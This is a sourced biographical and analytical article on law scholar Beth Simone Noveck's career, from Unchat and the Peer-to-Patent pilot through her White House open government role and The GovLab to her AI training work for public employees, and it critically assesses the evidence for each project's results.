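# Beth Simone Noveck: career from law scholar to New Jersey Chief AI Strategist

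## Legal training, online deliberation and Peer-to-Patent, to 2009

Beth Simone Noveck is an American law scholar who has spent about 25 years building ways for governments to draw on the public's knowledge, first with the web and later with artificial intelligence. She is a professor at Northeastern University in Boston. She led open government policy in the Obama White House and became New Jersey's first chief AI strategist in 2024. Her best-documented early project is Peer-to-Patent, a website where volunteers helped US patent examiners find out whether inventions were new.

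Noveck was born in 1971 and grew up in Toms River, New Jersey. She earned an AB in 1991 and an AM in 1992, both from Harvard. Her Northeastern University faculty page, *Beth Simone Noveck*, also lists a doctorate from the University of Innsbruck in Austria (1994) and a law degree from Yale (1997).

### Unchat and the New York Law School years

In 2002 Noveck and a team of technologists and democratic theorists built Unchat, a web program for live group deliberation. ParticipateDB's *Unchat*, an entry in a directory of civic software, reproduces the team's explanation that conversation on the web loses the visual signals and etiquette that keep a meeting in order. People in a text window can't see who is waiting to speak or who has gone on too long, as they could around a table. A single moderator can restore order, but also controls what the group hears. Unchat split the moderator's job among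 the participants, who could see the group around a virtual table and set the rules of their own conversation. The entry lists clients including Yale Law School, MIT, the Kettering Foundation and MacNeil Lehrer Productions, but gives no evidence that Unchat improved their discussions.

By then Noveck was teaching intellectual property, constitutional law and electronic democracy at New York Law School. She directed the school's Institute for Information Law and Policy and its Democracy Design Workshop, and founded the "Do Tank", whose website carried both Unchat and the later patent project. She also founded the State of Play conferences, on the law of virtual worlds (online game worlds with their own economies and rules), and co-edited a book of the same name for New York University Press.

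### Why examiners miss prior art

A patent gives its owner a monopoly of up to twenty years on an invention that is supposed to be new and not obvious. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) compares the application's claims, the numbered statements that define what the inventor would own, with prior art, the earlier publications or products that show whether a claimed invention is new. As Ho and Ouellette explain in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (2020), the office must allow a claim unless the examiner finds a proper legal basis for rejecting it. If the examiner misses relevant prior art, the office can therefore grant a patent it should have refused.

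Patent examiners missed prior art partly because they had little time to look for it. In Brookings' *Peer-to-Patent* (2009), the opening chapter of her book *Wiki Government*, Noveck writes that 5,500 examiners faced a backlog of a million applications and had fifteen to twenty hours to research each one and write up the findings. They mainly searched databases of old patents, applications and the references cited in them, which worked tolerably in fields where inventors patent everything. In software, much of the relevant material was in conference talks, badly labelled code and web discussions. The law did not require applicants to search for prior art, and they had a reason not to volunteer any, since it might defeat their application. Some instead overwhelmed the examiner with references.

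Noveck first proposed her answer in a blog post written after the spring term of 2005. She suggested that expert panels, recruited and ranked through the kind of reputation software that eBay used, would be "big enough, diverse enough, and democratic enough to replace the patent examiner". This proposal went further than anything she later built. *Wired News* reporter Daniel Terdiman covered the idea that July, and on the day his article appeared, Manny Schecter, a senior patent lawyer at IBM, wrote to her.

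IBM was the patent office's biggest customer, with 42,000 patents worldwide, and its lawyers had been considering similar reforms. They liked that a pilot needed no act of Congress. In spring 2006 the company gave New York Law School a research grant that freed Noveck from teaching for a semester. Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Red Hat, General Electric, CA and Intellectual Ventures followed with money and patent applications, and the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network added grants. Noveck concedes in the Brookings chapter that a scheme designed and funded by IBM alone would have looked like regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it is supposed to police. Including more technology companies only partly answers that concern, because most of them were also heavy users of the patent office.

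The patent office joined by the end of 2006, after Noveck's team promised to forward no more than ten items per application. Eric Hestenes, a former technology executive at a financial firm, led the programmers who built the million-dollar platform. Jack Harvey, who oversaw computer technology patents, ran the project inside the office. Law students wrote the instructions and privacy policy and made the explanatory videos. The law school also set up a Center for Patent Innovations to promote public participation in patenting, with Mark Webbink as executive director and Christopher Wong as Peer-to-Patent's project manager. In *Collaborative approach*, Wong and his colleague Jason Kreps also presented the site as a defense for open-source programmers against overly broad software patents.

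### How an application moved through the site

The site opened on June 15, 2007. At first it took patent applications for computer hardware and software, and from the second year it also took business methods. *Peer To Patent System May Become Model For Patent Offices* (Viana, 2008) mentions a business method application from Goldman Sachs for an electronic network of commodity buyers and sellers. Such an application went through the following stages:

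Applicants had to volunteer because the patent statute barred the office from accepting outsiders' references and comments without the applicant's written consent, as the lawyers Walter Egbert and Brian Boerman explained in Law Journal Newsletters. In return, the office examined the application out of turn, which could bring its first decision forward by as much as a year. After the applicant consented, the application went up on the website for four months. Student facilitators wrote a plain summary, worked out search terms and wrote to people in universities, companies and specialist blogs who might know the field.

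Anyone outside the patent office could register and join the group discussing an application. Members uploaded prior art, explained which claims it related to, and commented on one another's submissions. They also rated the submissions and each other. Noveck calls the principle behind the interface "visual deliberation", meaning that the screen should show a group its own work so that people can see which tasks remain and take one on. This is recognizably the thinking behind Unchat, applied to a much narrower task. At the end, the examiner received the group's ten highest-ranked references, with comments on their relevance.

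The examination then ran as usual. The examiner made a separate search, weighed the volunteers' references along with everything else, and applied the legal tests alone. The volunteers supplied technical information but had no vote on the patent, and this division of labor is the main difference between the pilot and the 2005 blog post.

Reviewers took on some legal risk. Anyone who had read an application would later find it hard to deny knowing about the patent, and in an infringement suit that knowledge can support a finding of willful infringement and triple damages. Egbert and Boerman noted that the site's code of conduct forbade applicants to exploit this, but doubted that a court would enforce that rule.

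### What the pilot's numbers count

Several tallies of the first pilot were made at different dates and for different purposes. The trade publication Nextgov reported the first-year results in *USPTO encouraged by peer patent review*. Three students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Loiselle, Lynch and Sherrerd, reviewed 125 examiners' decisions in *Evaluation of the Peer to Patent Pilot Program*, a study sponsored by the patent office. The office's own final figures are in USPTO's *A New Pilot Program Concerning Public Submission of Peer Reviewed Prior Art* (2015), a reprint of a 2010 notice.

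| Tally | Applications | Items of prior art | Use by examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nextgov, first year | 40 | 173 | Rejected 9 applications on volunteers' evidence and 3 more citing information from the pilot |
| Viana, December 2008 | 46 with a first review | not given | Cited 7 items from the site; in 8 other applications used art that examiner and volunteers had both found |
| Loiselle and colleagues | 125 | 438 | Used volunteers' art to reject in 26; cited it as pertinent in 43 |
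| USPTO, whole pilot | 189 | 603 | Rejected at least one claim on volunteers' art in 30; had not found that art themselves in 15 |

The last row counts thirty applications in which the examiner rejected at least one claim in the first office action, the opening written verdict. The applicant can then argue back or narrow the claim, and often still gets a patent. First-round rejection is also normal. Of the applications filed between 1996 and 2005, examiners allowed only 11.4 percent at that stage. The best measure of what the volunteers added is the 15 applications in which they supplied art that the examiner used and had not found. That is 8 percent of the 189, or somewhat more if some were still waiting for a first action when the office counted. The law school's first anniversary report gave a higher figure, 24 percent, but it counted applications in which the examiner's search did not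 turn up the volunteers' information, whether or not the examiner based a rejection on it.

More than 2,700 people registered with Peer-to-Patent, but only a little over 500 reviewed anything. In the first year, 44 percent of the reviewers who disclosed an employer worked for IBM, the project's first sponsor and one of its main applicants.

After the first year, 89 percent of participating examiners called the material useful and 73 percent wanted the program made regular practice, according to the Brookings chapter. The Worcester students also recommended expanding the program, at an estimated running cost of $500,000 a year, though they found that the website was confusing and that some submissions had temporarily gone missing inside the patent office. They wanted the limit of ten references cut to four so that examiners would have less irrelevant material to read.

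On October 19, 2010, when Noveck was in the Obama administration, the patent office and the law school announced a second pilot, which would take applications from October 25 until the following September. It extended to the life sciences and telecommunications, lowered the limit to six documents and had room for 1,000 applications, with at least 150 places initially reserved for small businesses and other small applicants. Lampe (2023), in *Crowdsourcing in patent examination*, counted 520 applications across both pilots, which leaves roughly 300 for the second, far below its capacity. The office then let the program end.

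### Did it improve examination?

Doubts about the model predated the data. *Bringing peer review to patents* (Biagioli, 2007), published days before the launch, endorsed the project's aims but questioned its reliance on self-selected volunteers, as in open-source software. Biagioli thought the editorial peer review used by journals was a better model. Michael Meurer, a law professor at Boston University, told Viana that interest would probably fade because the work was dull. Meurer also thought the project did not address the patent system's worst fault, which is that nobody can tell what a patent covers. An examiner may read a claim narrowly and dismiss a piece of prior art as irrelevant, and a court may later read the same claim broadly, a problem that more prior art does not solve.

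*The Unintended Consequences of Crowd-sourced Patent Examination*, a paper for a 2017 workshop at the University of Tokyo, was the first study to follow the pilot applications to their final outcomes. Benjamin Mitra-Kahn of IP Australia, the Australian patent office, and Jin-Hyuk Kim of the University of Colorado compared 225 applications posted on the site with 580 others drawn at random from the same technology classes. In the raw figures, examiners allowed 66 percent of the pilot applications and 62 percent of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

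But applicants had chosen to join the pilot, so the groups may have differed from the start. To account for this, the authors used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether people join a program but does not otherwise affect the outcome. They used the number of days between an application's filing and its publication. Applicants who had lost time over missing forms or drawings had more reason to want the pilot's free fast track, and the authors assume that such delays do not otherwise affect the examination.

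On that assumption, the program produced about 1.5 extra requests for continued examination per application. Applicants file these requests to reopen negotiations after a "final" rejection, and the patent office was trying to reduce them. Examiners also filed about 2.4 more search reports and added almost six more references after the first office action. The chance of allowance fell, though the estimate was statistically significant only by the loosest conventional standard. Among the pilot applications, those that attracted more prior art from volunteers fared no differently from those that attracted less. Mitra-Kahn and Kim suspect that public review encouraged applicants to keep contesting rejections and made examiners search harder, and they conclude that the office was wise to stop the program.

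The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Pilot applications averaged only 0.57 requests for continued examination in total, slightly fewer than the comparison group, so the estimated program effect of 1.5 comes entirely from the statistical correction. Applicants who forget to send in their drawings may also differ from other applicants in other ways.

The published version lends some support to both the finding and the caution. In *The unintended consequences of crowdsourcing prior art search*, Kim and Mitra-Kahn (2020) replaced the instrument with the difference in awareness of the program between domestic and foreign applicants. The extra requests and searching remained, but the effect on allowance disappeared. The published version also reports a substantial rise in later citations to the pilot's patents and applications, which was absent from the first version.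 Such citations are a common proxy for an invention's importance.

Lampe instead asked whether the volunteers changed what examiners looked at. The 520 pilot applications were no more or less likely to become patents than several hundred thousand others from the same years and technology classes. Those that did become patents listed about 40 percent more references to material other than patents, and their examiners cited patents from less typical fields. This is close to what Noveck had promised. But Lampe did not correct for applicants' decision to join the pilot, and the count of non-patent references includes everything listed on the patent, so part of the increase may be the volunteers' own submissions.

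Only one study in this literature avoids self-selection, and it did not test Peer-to-Patent. Ho and Ouellette, two Stanford law professors, ran a three-year randomized field experiment in which 336 prominent scientists agreed to comment on pending applications chosen at random. The design is closer to Biagioli's editorial model than to Noveck's open call. Examiners who received the comments searched more, cited more scientific literature and were less likely to grant the application initially. Outside expertise can therefore influence examiners, but the effects were much weaker than earlier writers had led Ho and Ouellette to expect. The costs were also much higher than expected, largely because the research team had to rework the scientists' remarks into a form the patent office would accept. In Peer-to-Patent, law students and volunteers had done much of that work for free.

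Outside input made examiners search more in each case where researchers measured this effect. Kim and Mitra-Kahn treat the extra searching as a burden on an overstretched office, while Ho and Ouellette treat it as part of what peer review is supposed to achieve. Which view is right depends on whether the extra searching led to better patents, and none of these studies measures that directly.

### Foreign offices and the America Invents Act

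Noveck founded the GovLab, a research center, in 2012. Its *Peer to Patent* credits the Peer-to-Patent project with prompting pilots in Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and with eventually leading to the looser rules on outside submissions that Congress wrote into the America Invents Act of 2011.

The claim about foreign offices is mostly correct. Viana reported that Japan consulted New York Law School on operations, outreach and evaluation before starting its Community Patent Review in the summer of 2008. In Australia, the Queensland University of Technology ran a version with IP Australia and New York Law School. Britain followed more slowly than Noveck described. In her 2009 chapter, she wrote that the British and Japanese offices were launching sites in 2008 and 2009, but the British arrangement still lacked final sign-off in December 2008. When the second American pilot had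 just closed, Alasdair Poore wrote in *Intellectual Property Magazine* that the British one was unfinished. There is little on South Korea beyond a statement that a pilot took place. The British, Japanese and Australian trials all drew few applicants and few experts, and Poore doubted that such schemes would ever expose applications to wide scrutiny by people skilled in the field.

The claim that Peer-to-Patent led Congress to change the law is weaker. The 2011 act allows anyone to send the office prior art on a pending application, with an explanation of its relevance, without the applicant's consent. Peer-to-Patent had to work around the need for that consent. But by Noveck's own account, the reform bills left over from the 2007–08 session already contained provisions for third-party comment, and the 2009 bill had one too. Legislators were proposing the change while the first pilot was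 still running, so the rule cannot have originated in the pilot's final results, though they may have helped it advance. Obama's campaign platform had called for making Peer-to-Patent part of regular procedure, the US Chamber of Commerce had endorsed it, and by 2010 the patent office was stating officially that the public could find useful prior art. It would be fair to say that Peer-to-Patent contributed to the change, but The GovLab cites no evidence from the legislative record that it led to it.

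A more direct successor is Ask Patents, a section of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange where users look for prior art. It followed a 2011 recommendation from New York Law School. Wong, the former project manager, worked on public participation at the patent office as a Presidential Innovation Fellow in 2014–15.

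## Open government in the White House and Downing Street, 2009 to 2011

While the first Peer-to-Patent pilot was still running, Noveck joined the Obama-Biden transition team, where she worked on innovation, technology and government reform. In March 2009 she took leave from New York Law School to become White House deputy chief technology officer for open government. According to Federal News Network's *OSTP loses another deputy CTO* (2011), she led the administration's open government work from the beginning and coordinated how agencies planned and carried it out.

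Noveck worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president but does not command other agencies. She could consult, draft and persuade, but to turn a proposal into an instruction to the whole executive branch she needed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and regulations.

### From *Wiki Government* to a presidential memorandum

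Noveck's book *Wiki Government* (2009) drew on the patent project to make a general argument about how agencies make decisions. She argued that officials rarely know everything a decision requires, that people outside government often know some of what they lack, and that the web makes it easy to ask them. But a general invitation to comment mostly brings in opinions, so an agency should break a problem into small questions, put each one to people likely to know the answer, and let them check one another's work. The official still decides, as the patent examiner did. She presented Mozilla and Wikipedia as models at a Baltimore conference of state technology chiefs, covered in *Obama Aide Looks to Open Source Government*.

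The book's premise was already official policy when she took up the post. On January 21, 2009, his first full day in office, President Obama told agency heads that government should be transparent, participatory and collaborative. Obama (2009) wrote in *Memorandum on Transparency and Open Government* that "Knowledge is widely dispersed in society" and that officials benefit from access to it. He told agencies to give the public more chances to take part in policymaking, and to work with nonprofits, businesses and individuals as well as with each other. The wording is close to Noveck's, though only the president's name is on the document.

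Obama gave the chief technology officer 120 days to coordinate recommendations for a directive that the head of OMB would issue. He also stated that the memorandum created no rights enforceable in court.

### The 2009 consultation

Noveck's first large task was to ask the public what the directive should contain. Federal employees had discussed the subject on an internal wiki that spring, and the public stage opened on May 21, the day the recommendations were due. *The Obama Administration's Open Government Initiative* (Ginsberg, 2011), a Congressional Research Service study, describes how the public stage worked.

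It began with brainstorming on a site that the National Academy of Public Administration hosted, where anyone could post an idea and vote others up or down. The site collected 4,205 suggestions and comments. A proposal to put documents online once an agency had released them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) scored 288, and a proposal for "peace-officer ninjas" scored minus 19. Of the entries, 1,614 were about transparency and only 294 were about collaboration, the idea closest to Noveck's book.

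Noveck wrote on the White House blog that her team treated votes as a sign of enthusiasm but gave them little weight in judging relevance, since the ideas with the best-organized support were not always the most workable. The team set aside product endorsements and anything that needed an act of Congress or a constitutional amendment, and kept proposals about single agencies for later. Giving votes little weight protected the process from organized campaigns, but it also meant that an idea with a high score could still be passed over.

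On June 3 the consultation moved to the OSTP blog, where the questions were narrower. In one post, Noveck used the example of data on airline delays. Regulators might need the data to be accurate, travelers might need it to cover every airline, and companies building services on it might need it quickly. She asked readers which an agency should put first if it could not have all three. This was closer to the method of Peer-to-Patent, but fewer people seem to have taken part. A post by a colleague at OMB asking how to improve FOIA and the government's information policy drew 58 responses.

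In the last stage, from June 22 to July 6, participants used an online writing tool to draft recommendations and rate each other's versions. One group proposed rebuilding agencies' technical capacity to publish information, and another wanted an expert panel on how to run a federal website.

When the directive finally appeared, OMB's director, Peter Orszag, said in the White House's *Administration Launches Comprehensive Open Government Plan* (2009) that it had been "significantly shaped by the collective wisdom of the American people". Ginsberg considers the extent of that influence unclear. The directive does include measures similar to several of the public's suggestions, among them an open government link for every agency, a dashboard to track progress, and a review of the rules on paperwork and web cookies, but officials may already have had the same ideas. It does not include a suggested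 penalty for agencies that mishandled FOIA requests, perhaps by fining officials personally, as India does.

### What the directive required

Orszag issued the Open Government Directive on December 8, 2009, more than six months late. POGO's *The Magna Carta for Transparency?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes its main provisions. The deadlines ran from the date of issue:

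| Deadline | Each agency | OMB and White House officials |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days (January 22, 2010) | Publish three "high-value" datasets not previously online, and register them on Data.gov; name a senior official to answer for the quality of its spending data | Set up a working group on openness |
| 60 days (February 6) | Open a web page for its open government work and take public comments there | Launch a public dashboard of agencies' progress; set quality standards for spending data |
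| 90 days (March 8) | | Issue guidance on prizes and challenges |
| 120 days (April 7) | Publish an open government plan | Issue a strategy on spending transparency; review rules that hinder openness, such as those under the Paperwork Reduction Act |
| Every year | Cut any significant backlog of FOIA requests by 10 percent | |

Agencies had to invite comments on their draft plans and respond to what people sent in through the web page. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive government secrecy, welcomed the directive for going beyond the usual rhetoric and imposing real publication duties with deadlines. But the directive set no penalty for agencies that ignored it. Two days later, Aneesh Chopra, the federal chief technology officer, and Vivek Kundra, the chief information officer, told a Senate task force that watchdog groups and the public would hold agencies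 to account.

### Data.gov, Challenge.gov and the division of work

Short biographies of Noveck often credit her with helping to create Data.gov and Challenge.gov. Other officials had the main responsibility for both.

In May 2009 Kundra launched Data.gov, a catalog from which anyone can download federal datasets. He also promoted the datasets that agencies released under the directive. Noveck used the consultation to ask how to make the site more useful and which datasets agencies should publish first.

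In September 2010 the General Services Administration opened Challenge.gov, a site that lists contests in which agencies offer prizes for solving a problem. Jeffrey Zients, a deputy director of OMB, had issued the policy behind it that March. Noveck announced a summit on prizes, which the White House and the Case Foundation held on April 30 for more than 200 people from government and business, and reported on it live with OSTP staff. She had also written admiringly about Manor, a Texas town of 5,800, where residents earned points called "innobucks" for suggesting improvements and could trade a million of them for a day as mayor. A prize contest fits the argument of *Wiki Government* better than a data catalog does, because it puts a defined problem to people who may be able to solve it.

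Chopra and Kundra presented the directive to the public and took charge of grading agencies' plans. Cass Sunstein, who ran OMB's regulatory office, reinterpreted the paperwork rules. Noveck ran the public consultation, coordinated the plans and worked on loosening the long-standing restrictions on federal websites' use of cookies.

### What agencies did

Every cabinet agency published a plan by the April deadline. Noveck surveyed the plans on the White House blog. Her examples included a searchable database of workplace safety enforcement from the Department of Labor, the education secretary's daily schedule, and a NASA contract that let outside programmers contribute to its software. She noted that agencies were opening up to the public without new laws, regulations or budgets. This made the plans quick to start but left them dependent on staff who had other jobs.

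OMB graded the plans on thirty criteria. No agency failed, but only a few, including NASA and the Department of Transportation, met expectations on all of them. Nearly every agency got the top mark on the simpler requirements, such as the web page and the datasets. These grades are weak evidence, because Ginsberg found no definition of the ratings and no explanation when OMB raised a rating.

Outside reviewers were more critical, particularly of the agencies in charge of open government policy. OpenTheGovernment.org, a coalition of journalists, librarians and advocacy groups, audited the plans in April 2010 and ranked NASA first. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, the five lowest scores went to the departments of Justice, Energy, Defense and the Treasury, and to OMB. OMB was enforcing the directive, and Justice set government policy on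 FOIA requests. The advocacy group OMB Watch also ranked OMB near the bottom in a separate review of agency web pages.

By January 19, 2011, Data.gov offered 305,088 datasets, but the Census Bureau and the Geological Survey had supplied 91 percent of them, and many agencies had posted three or fewer. The content was a bigger problem than the uneven distribution. A dataset counted as "high-value" if it served any of several purposes, such as creating economic opportunity, so an agency could comply without disclosing anything about its own conduct. The highway safety agency, for instance, released ratings of how easy child car seats were to use, which parents could use but which revealed nothing about how the agency made its decisions. Jerry Brito, a law professor at George Mason University, objected that transparency should mean government "disclosing its own actions and not just information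 on those it regulates". Ginsberg reached much the same view and suggested calling such releases data accessibility.

Compliance with the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) is a better test of whether agencies were disclosing their own conduct. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, found in March 2010 that fewer than a third of agencies had made concrete changes to their FOIA practices in response to the administration's instructions. Noveck did not run FOIA policy, but the finding is evidence against the claim that the White House was changing how Washington worked.

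Observers disagreed about what agencies' compliance showed. When Noveck left, InformationWeek said the open government initiatives had already changed agency culture and noted that every agency now had a plan, according to ExecutiveGov's summary. Andrea di Maio, a technology analyst quoted in GovLoop's *Beth Noveck Leaving the White House is No Big Loss*, thought that a few agencies were doing good things while most were still working out how to do more than the directive required. Di Maio's view fits the audits better, since a plan that an agency had to publish is weak evidence that its culture had changed.

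Later critics focused on enforcement and participation. In *Transparency Without Accountability*, Shkabatur (2012) called for stronger enforcement and saw lawsuits and public advocacy as ways to hold agencies to account. Obama's memorandum had expressly barred its use as a basis for lawsuits. After the White House published its second national plan for open government in December 2013, Tina Nabatchi, who studies public participation, praised the plan's commitments on transparency and collaboration but judged progress on participation disappointing.

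### Noveck's explanations

Noveck came to agree that asking the public had worked badly. In GovInsider's *Obama's Open Gov Guru*, an interview seven years after the memorandum, she called much public engagement "remarkably inefficient". Governments relied on what she called the open call, in which an agency asks everyone for an opinion and hopes the right people answer. She wanted agencies to search for people with relevant skills or experience, using people's own descriptions of what they know and endorsements from peers as well as formal credentials. She also thought Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance had made the administration's talk of openness look hypocritical.

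Part of the difficulty was legal. A review of her 2015 book *Smart Citizens, Smarter State* in Boston Review describes two laws that she wanted to change. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed to expose corporate influence on policy, makes it hard for agencies to consult outside experts at short notice. The Paperwork Reduction Act, meant to spare the public from filling in forms, requires agencies to get OMB's clearance before they collect information from the public, even through a simple web survey.

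Sunstein had eased the second problem in April 2010 by confirming that many uses of social media needed no clearance. But the exemption he cited for general requests for comment applied only if commenters did not have to give more information about themselves than was needed to identify them. An agency could therefore put out an open call, the kind of consultation Noveck considered least useful, without clearance. A site that required volunteers to describe their expertise might still need it.

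By 2026 she was putting more emphasis on the volume of public comments. In *How technology can help save democracy* (West and Noveck, 2026), a Brookings podcast about her book *Reboot*, she recalled that the Obama team had asked the public what it should do in its first hundred days and received 125,000 comments. She said governments rarely ask because "we do not have the ability to listen". She now expects AI to sort and summarize what people send in.

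This account is plausible for very large consultations, but it explains little about the one Noveck ran in 2009. It drew a few thousand entries, and she wrote at the time that her team had read and considered all the proposals. Ginsberg found that many of the public's comments offered no viable policy, a problem that faster reading would not have fixed. Noveck's earlier explanation, that the government put broad questions to whoever happened to take part, fits the 2009 evidence better.

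Late in Noveck's tenure, the administration proposed a tool closer to the patent model. On December 8, 2010, OMB and the General Services Administration asked for help designing ExpertNet, a website where officials could put questions to people with relevant knowledge and get answers in a manageable form. The plan had no funding and relied on adapting existing software. The comment period ran until January 23, 2011, and Noveck left before it closed.

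### Departure and the British appointment

Nextgov's *Deputy CTO leaving White House* (2011) reported that Noveck would leave on January 15 and return to New York Law School. Andrew McLaughlin, the deputy chief technology officer for internet policy, had announced his departure a few weeks earlier. The White House had not named Noveck's successor when Nextgov's *White House Open Gov Post Vacant* (2011) appeared, around the second anniversary of the president's memorandum. E Pluribus Unum's *White House deputy CTO for open government Beth Noveck returns to teaching* (2011) noted that the MacArthur Foundation had awarded her a grant on January 11 to develop a research program.

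Four months later, on May 16, 2011, George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, told a Google conference that the government had "just recruited" Noveck to help with what he called open source policy making. Bristol Wireless' *Ukgov talks the talk, but can it walk the walk?* (2011) quoted the passage from an advance text that the Treasury had released. Biographies usually describe her as an adviser to the prime minister, David Cameron, but The Register (2011) reported that the Treasury had hired her.

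Osborne said the government was already using "the wisdom of the crowd" to decide which regulations to reform or abolish. ITPro's *Osborne expects big business from big data* reported that he also promised to release some of the most valuable datasets on government servers within twelve months. Both policies were under way or planned when he announced Noveck's appointment, so neither shows what she achieved. The coverage dates from the announcement and describes what the government hoped she would do. There is no comparable account of advice she gave or of any policy that resulted.

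## The GovLab, from New York University to Northeastern, 2012 to 2026

Soon after returning to New York Law School, Noveck took leave again to become a visiting professor at both New York University's Wagner School, which trains people for public service, and the MIT Media Lab, according to Personal Democracy's *Beth Noveck*. In 2012 she founded the Governance Lab, or The GovLab, at NYU to design and study ways for public institutions to get help from people outside them. Stefaan Verhulst, who had worked at Oxford and the Markle Foundation, became its chief research and development officer, and some accounts call him a co-founder.

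A grant from the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, an early funder, paid for the GovLab Academy, a free website of videos, readings and exercises on the center's methods. The GovLab and the MIT Media Lab launched it in October 2013 (The GovLab, 2013).

In March 2014, the MacArthur Foundation gave a much larger sum, $5 million over three years, for a Research Network on Opening Governance. Noveck chaired the network, Verhulst led its research and Andrew Young coordinated it. The GovLab's *New Research Network to Study and Design Innovative Ways of Solving Public* (2014) lists the other members, including Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, and Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center. Route Fifty's *Public interest labs to test open governance solutions* (2014) reported that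 Google's philanthropic arm also contributed so that the network could build software and run experiments with governments.

Noveck said the network would give officials "evidence of what works and what does not", which her earlier projects had lacked. But *Research Network on Opening Governance*, the MacArthur Foundation's summary of the program it funded until 2018, largely repeats the 2014 announcement in the past tense and gives no findings.

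After Wagner, NYU's public service school, Noveck held a visiting chair at the university's engineering school, now called Tandon, and in March 2018 she became a professor in its Department of Technology, Culture and Society, according to *Power Moves* (Woods, 2018). She remained a professor and director of The GovLab when New Jersey appointed her its first chief innovation officer that August (NYU Tandon, 2018).

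From 2018 to 2021 she also sat on German Chancellor Angela Merkel's Digital Council, according to Creative Bureaucracy. The council's nine members advised Merkel on how digital technology was changing society. As with her British appointment, the biographies do not describe any specific advice she gave.

### Two books and a change of emphasis

In *Smart Citizens, Smarter State* (2015), Noveck argued that government bureaucracies are weak because of how public life became a profession in the industrial age. Parnassus Books, in its description of the book, calls these bureaucracies poorly suited to solving complex problems on their own. Noveck proposed using technology to find outsiders with the right knowledge, which was also her answer to the failings of the open call.

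That remedy depends on officials who can define a problem, find the right people and act on what they learn. *Solving Public Problems* (2021) covers those skills. The Burnes Center at Northeastern University, which Noveck now directs, offers a free twelve-part course of the same name that teaches people to use data alongside a community's own knowledge and to see a project through. By 2021 she was writing regularly about training civil servants, and most of her later projects include some teaching.

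### CrowdLaw and the Brazilian Senate

The GovLab's methods differ in who can take part. Smarter Crowdsourcing puts a defined problem to selected experts. The GovLab and the Inter-American Development Bank used it to produce handbooks of proposals on corruption in 2018 and COVID-19 in 2020. CrowdLaw, The GovLab's name for public participation in lawmaking, is open to anyone. Noveck promoted it in 2018 in an academic article and a *Washington Post* piece, which argued that CrowdLaw could do for democracy what elections could not.

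Her most developed example is the Brazilian Senate, which runs its own system. Noveck, in *Why the Future of Democracy May Depend on AI*, a summary of her 2026 book, tells the story of Joca, a four-year-old golden retriever that died on a hot airport tarmac after an airline's mistake. There was a national outcry, and a young man in São Paulo named Fernando used it to start a law:

1. Fernando went to the Senate's website and drafted a proposal on the safe transport of animals.
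2. Other citizens signed on to it.
3. Senators held a hearing, where they put some questions to witnesses that members of the public had written.
4. The proposal became, in Noveck's words, "the basis for an actual law".

This differs from an ordinary petition mainly in the third step. A petition shows legislators how many people want something, while a question for a witness can raise a fact or difficulty the senators had not considered. In the Brookings podcast (West and Noveck), Noveck said that the public now supplies the vast majority of the questions senators ask at hearings. She counted four channels for participation, including one that lets school classes propose legislation.

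The case shows that one citizen's idea can get a hearing in a national legislature. How much Fernando changed is harder to judge, because Noveck doesn't name the law or identify which of its provisions came from the proposal, and senators might have acted anyway after a public outcry of that size. A single success also can't show how many proposals fail. The GovLab did study a whole system in Spain, and in March 2022 Noveck and three colleagues published a data-driven evaluation of Decide Madrid, the city's participation website. Northeastern University lists the evaluation among her publications.

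### The move to Northeastern

Noveck joined Northeastern University in July 2021, and the GovLab moved with her. The university's *New Faculty Spotlight* lists her in the Department of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering, with joint appointments in law; arts, media and design; and social sciences and humanities.

In April 2022 Northeastern launched the Burnes Center for Social Change with Noveck as founding director. A $20 million gift from the Burnes family funded it, according to the university's *Northeastern launches the Burnes Center for Social Change*. Nonnie Burnes, a Massachusetts judge and later the state's insurance commissioner, had studied law at Northeastern and served as a trustee. She planned the center with the university's president, Joseph Aoun, and made it a priority after a cancer diagnosis. She died in August 2021.

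The center's founding idea was that people can learn to solve public problems, much as Noveck had argued in her book that year. Burnes's husband, Richard, a venture capitalist, wanted the center to take risks and said of its experiments, "I want to see it fail in some things".

The announcement named climate change, racial justice and urban education as subjects. The center has since shifted much of its work to AI, which features in half of the twelve projects it now lists. Three projects still concern education, two on literacy and one on disability, but none is about climate change.

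### InnovateUS and the question of results

The center's largest project is InnovateUS, which Noveck founded to give public employees free training in digital, innovation and AI skills. It offers live workshops and self-paced courses. Donors pay for it, and The GovLab says that $7 million from Google was announced in October 2024. Google also sells AI to governments, which creates a possible conflict of interest similar to the one Peer-to-Patent had with its corporate sponsors, although nothing indicates that Google has influenced the courses.

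By October 2026 InnovateUS had trained more than 250,000 people. Lee Rainie, a member of the old MacArthur network, and Gregory Porumbescu of Rutgers University gave that figure in *From Curiosity to Capability*, an article on Noveck's blog, Reboot Democracy. The total includes 32,981 people in Washington, DC, about 29,000 in Indiana and 28,000 in Ohio. Although the article's title refers to training public servants "on AI", the total also covers courses in data analysis and human-centered design (planning a service around the people who use it), so the number who studied AI may be smaller.

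Rainie and Porumbescu were introducing the first report from the Observatory of Public Sector AI, the research arm of InnovateUS. Nearly two-thirds of participants said they had no workplace experience with generative AI. McCue (2026), in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use*, adds that people less familiar with AI knew of few uses for it beyond writing reports and summarizing files. These findings suggest that the courses reach beginners.

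Participants were more confident after the training, but that doesn't show they worked differently. Rainie and Porumbescu treat the training's effect on everyday work and on services as an open question. Noveck took the same position in an article she co-wrote with them for Fast Company that month.

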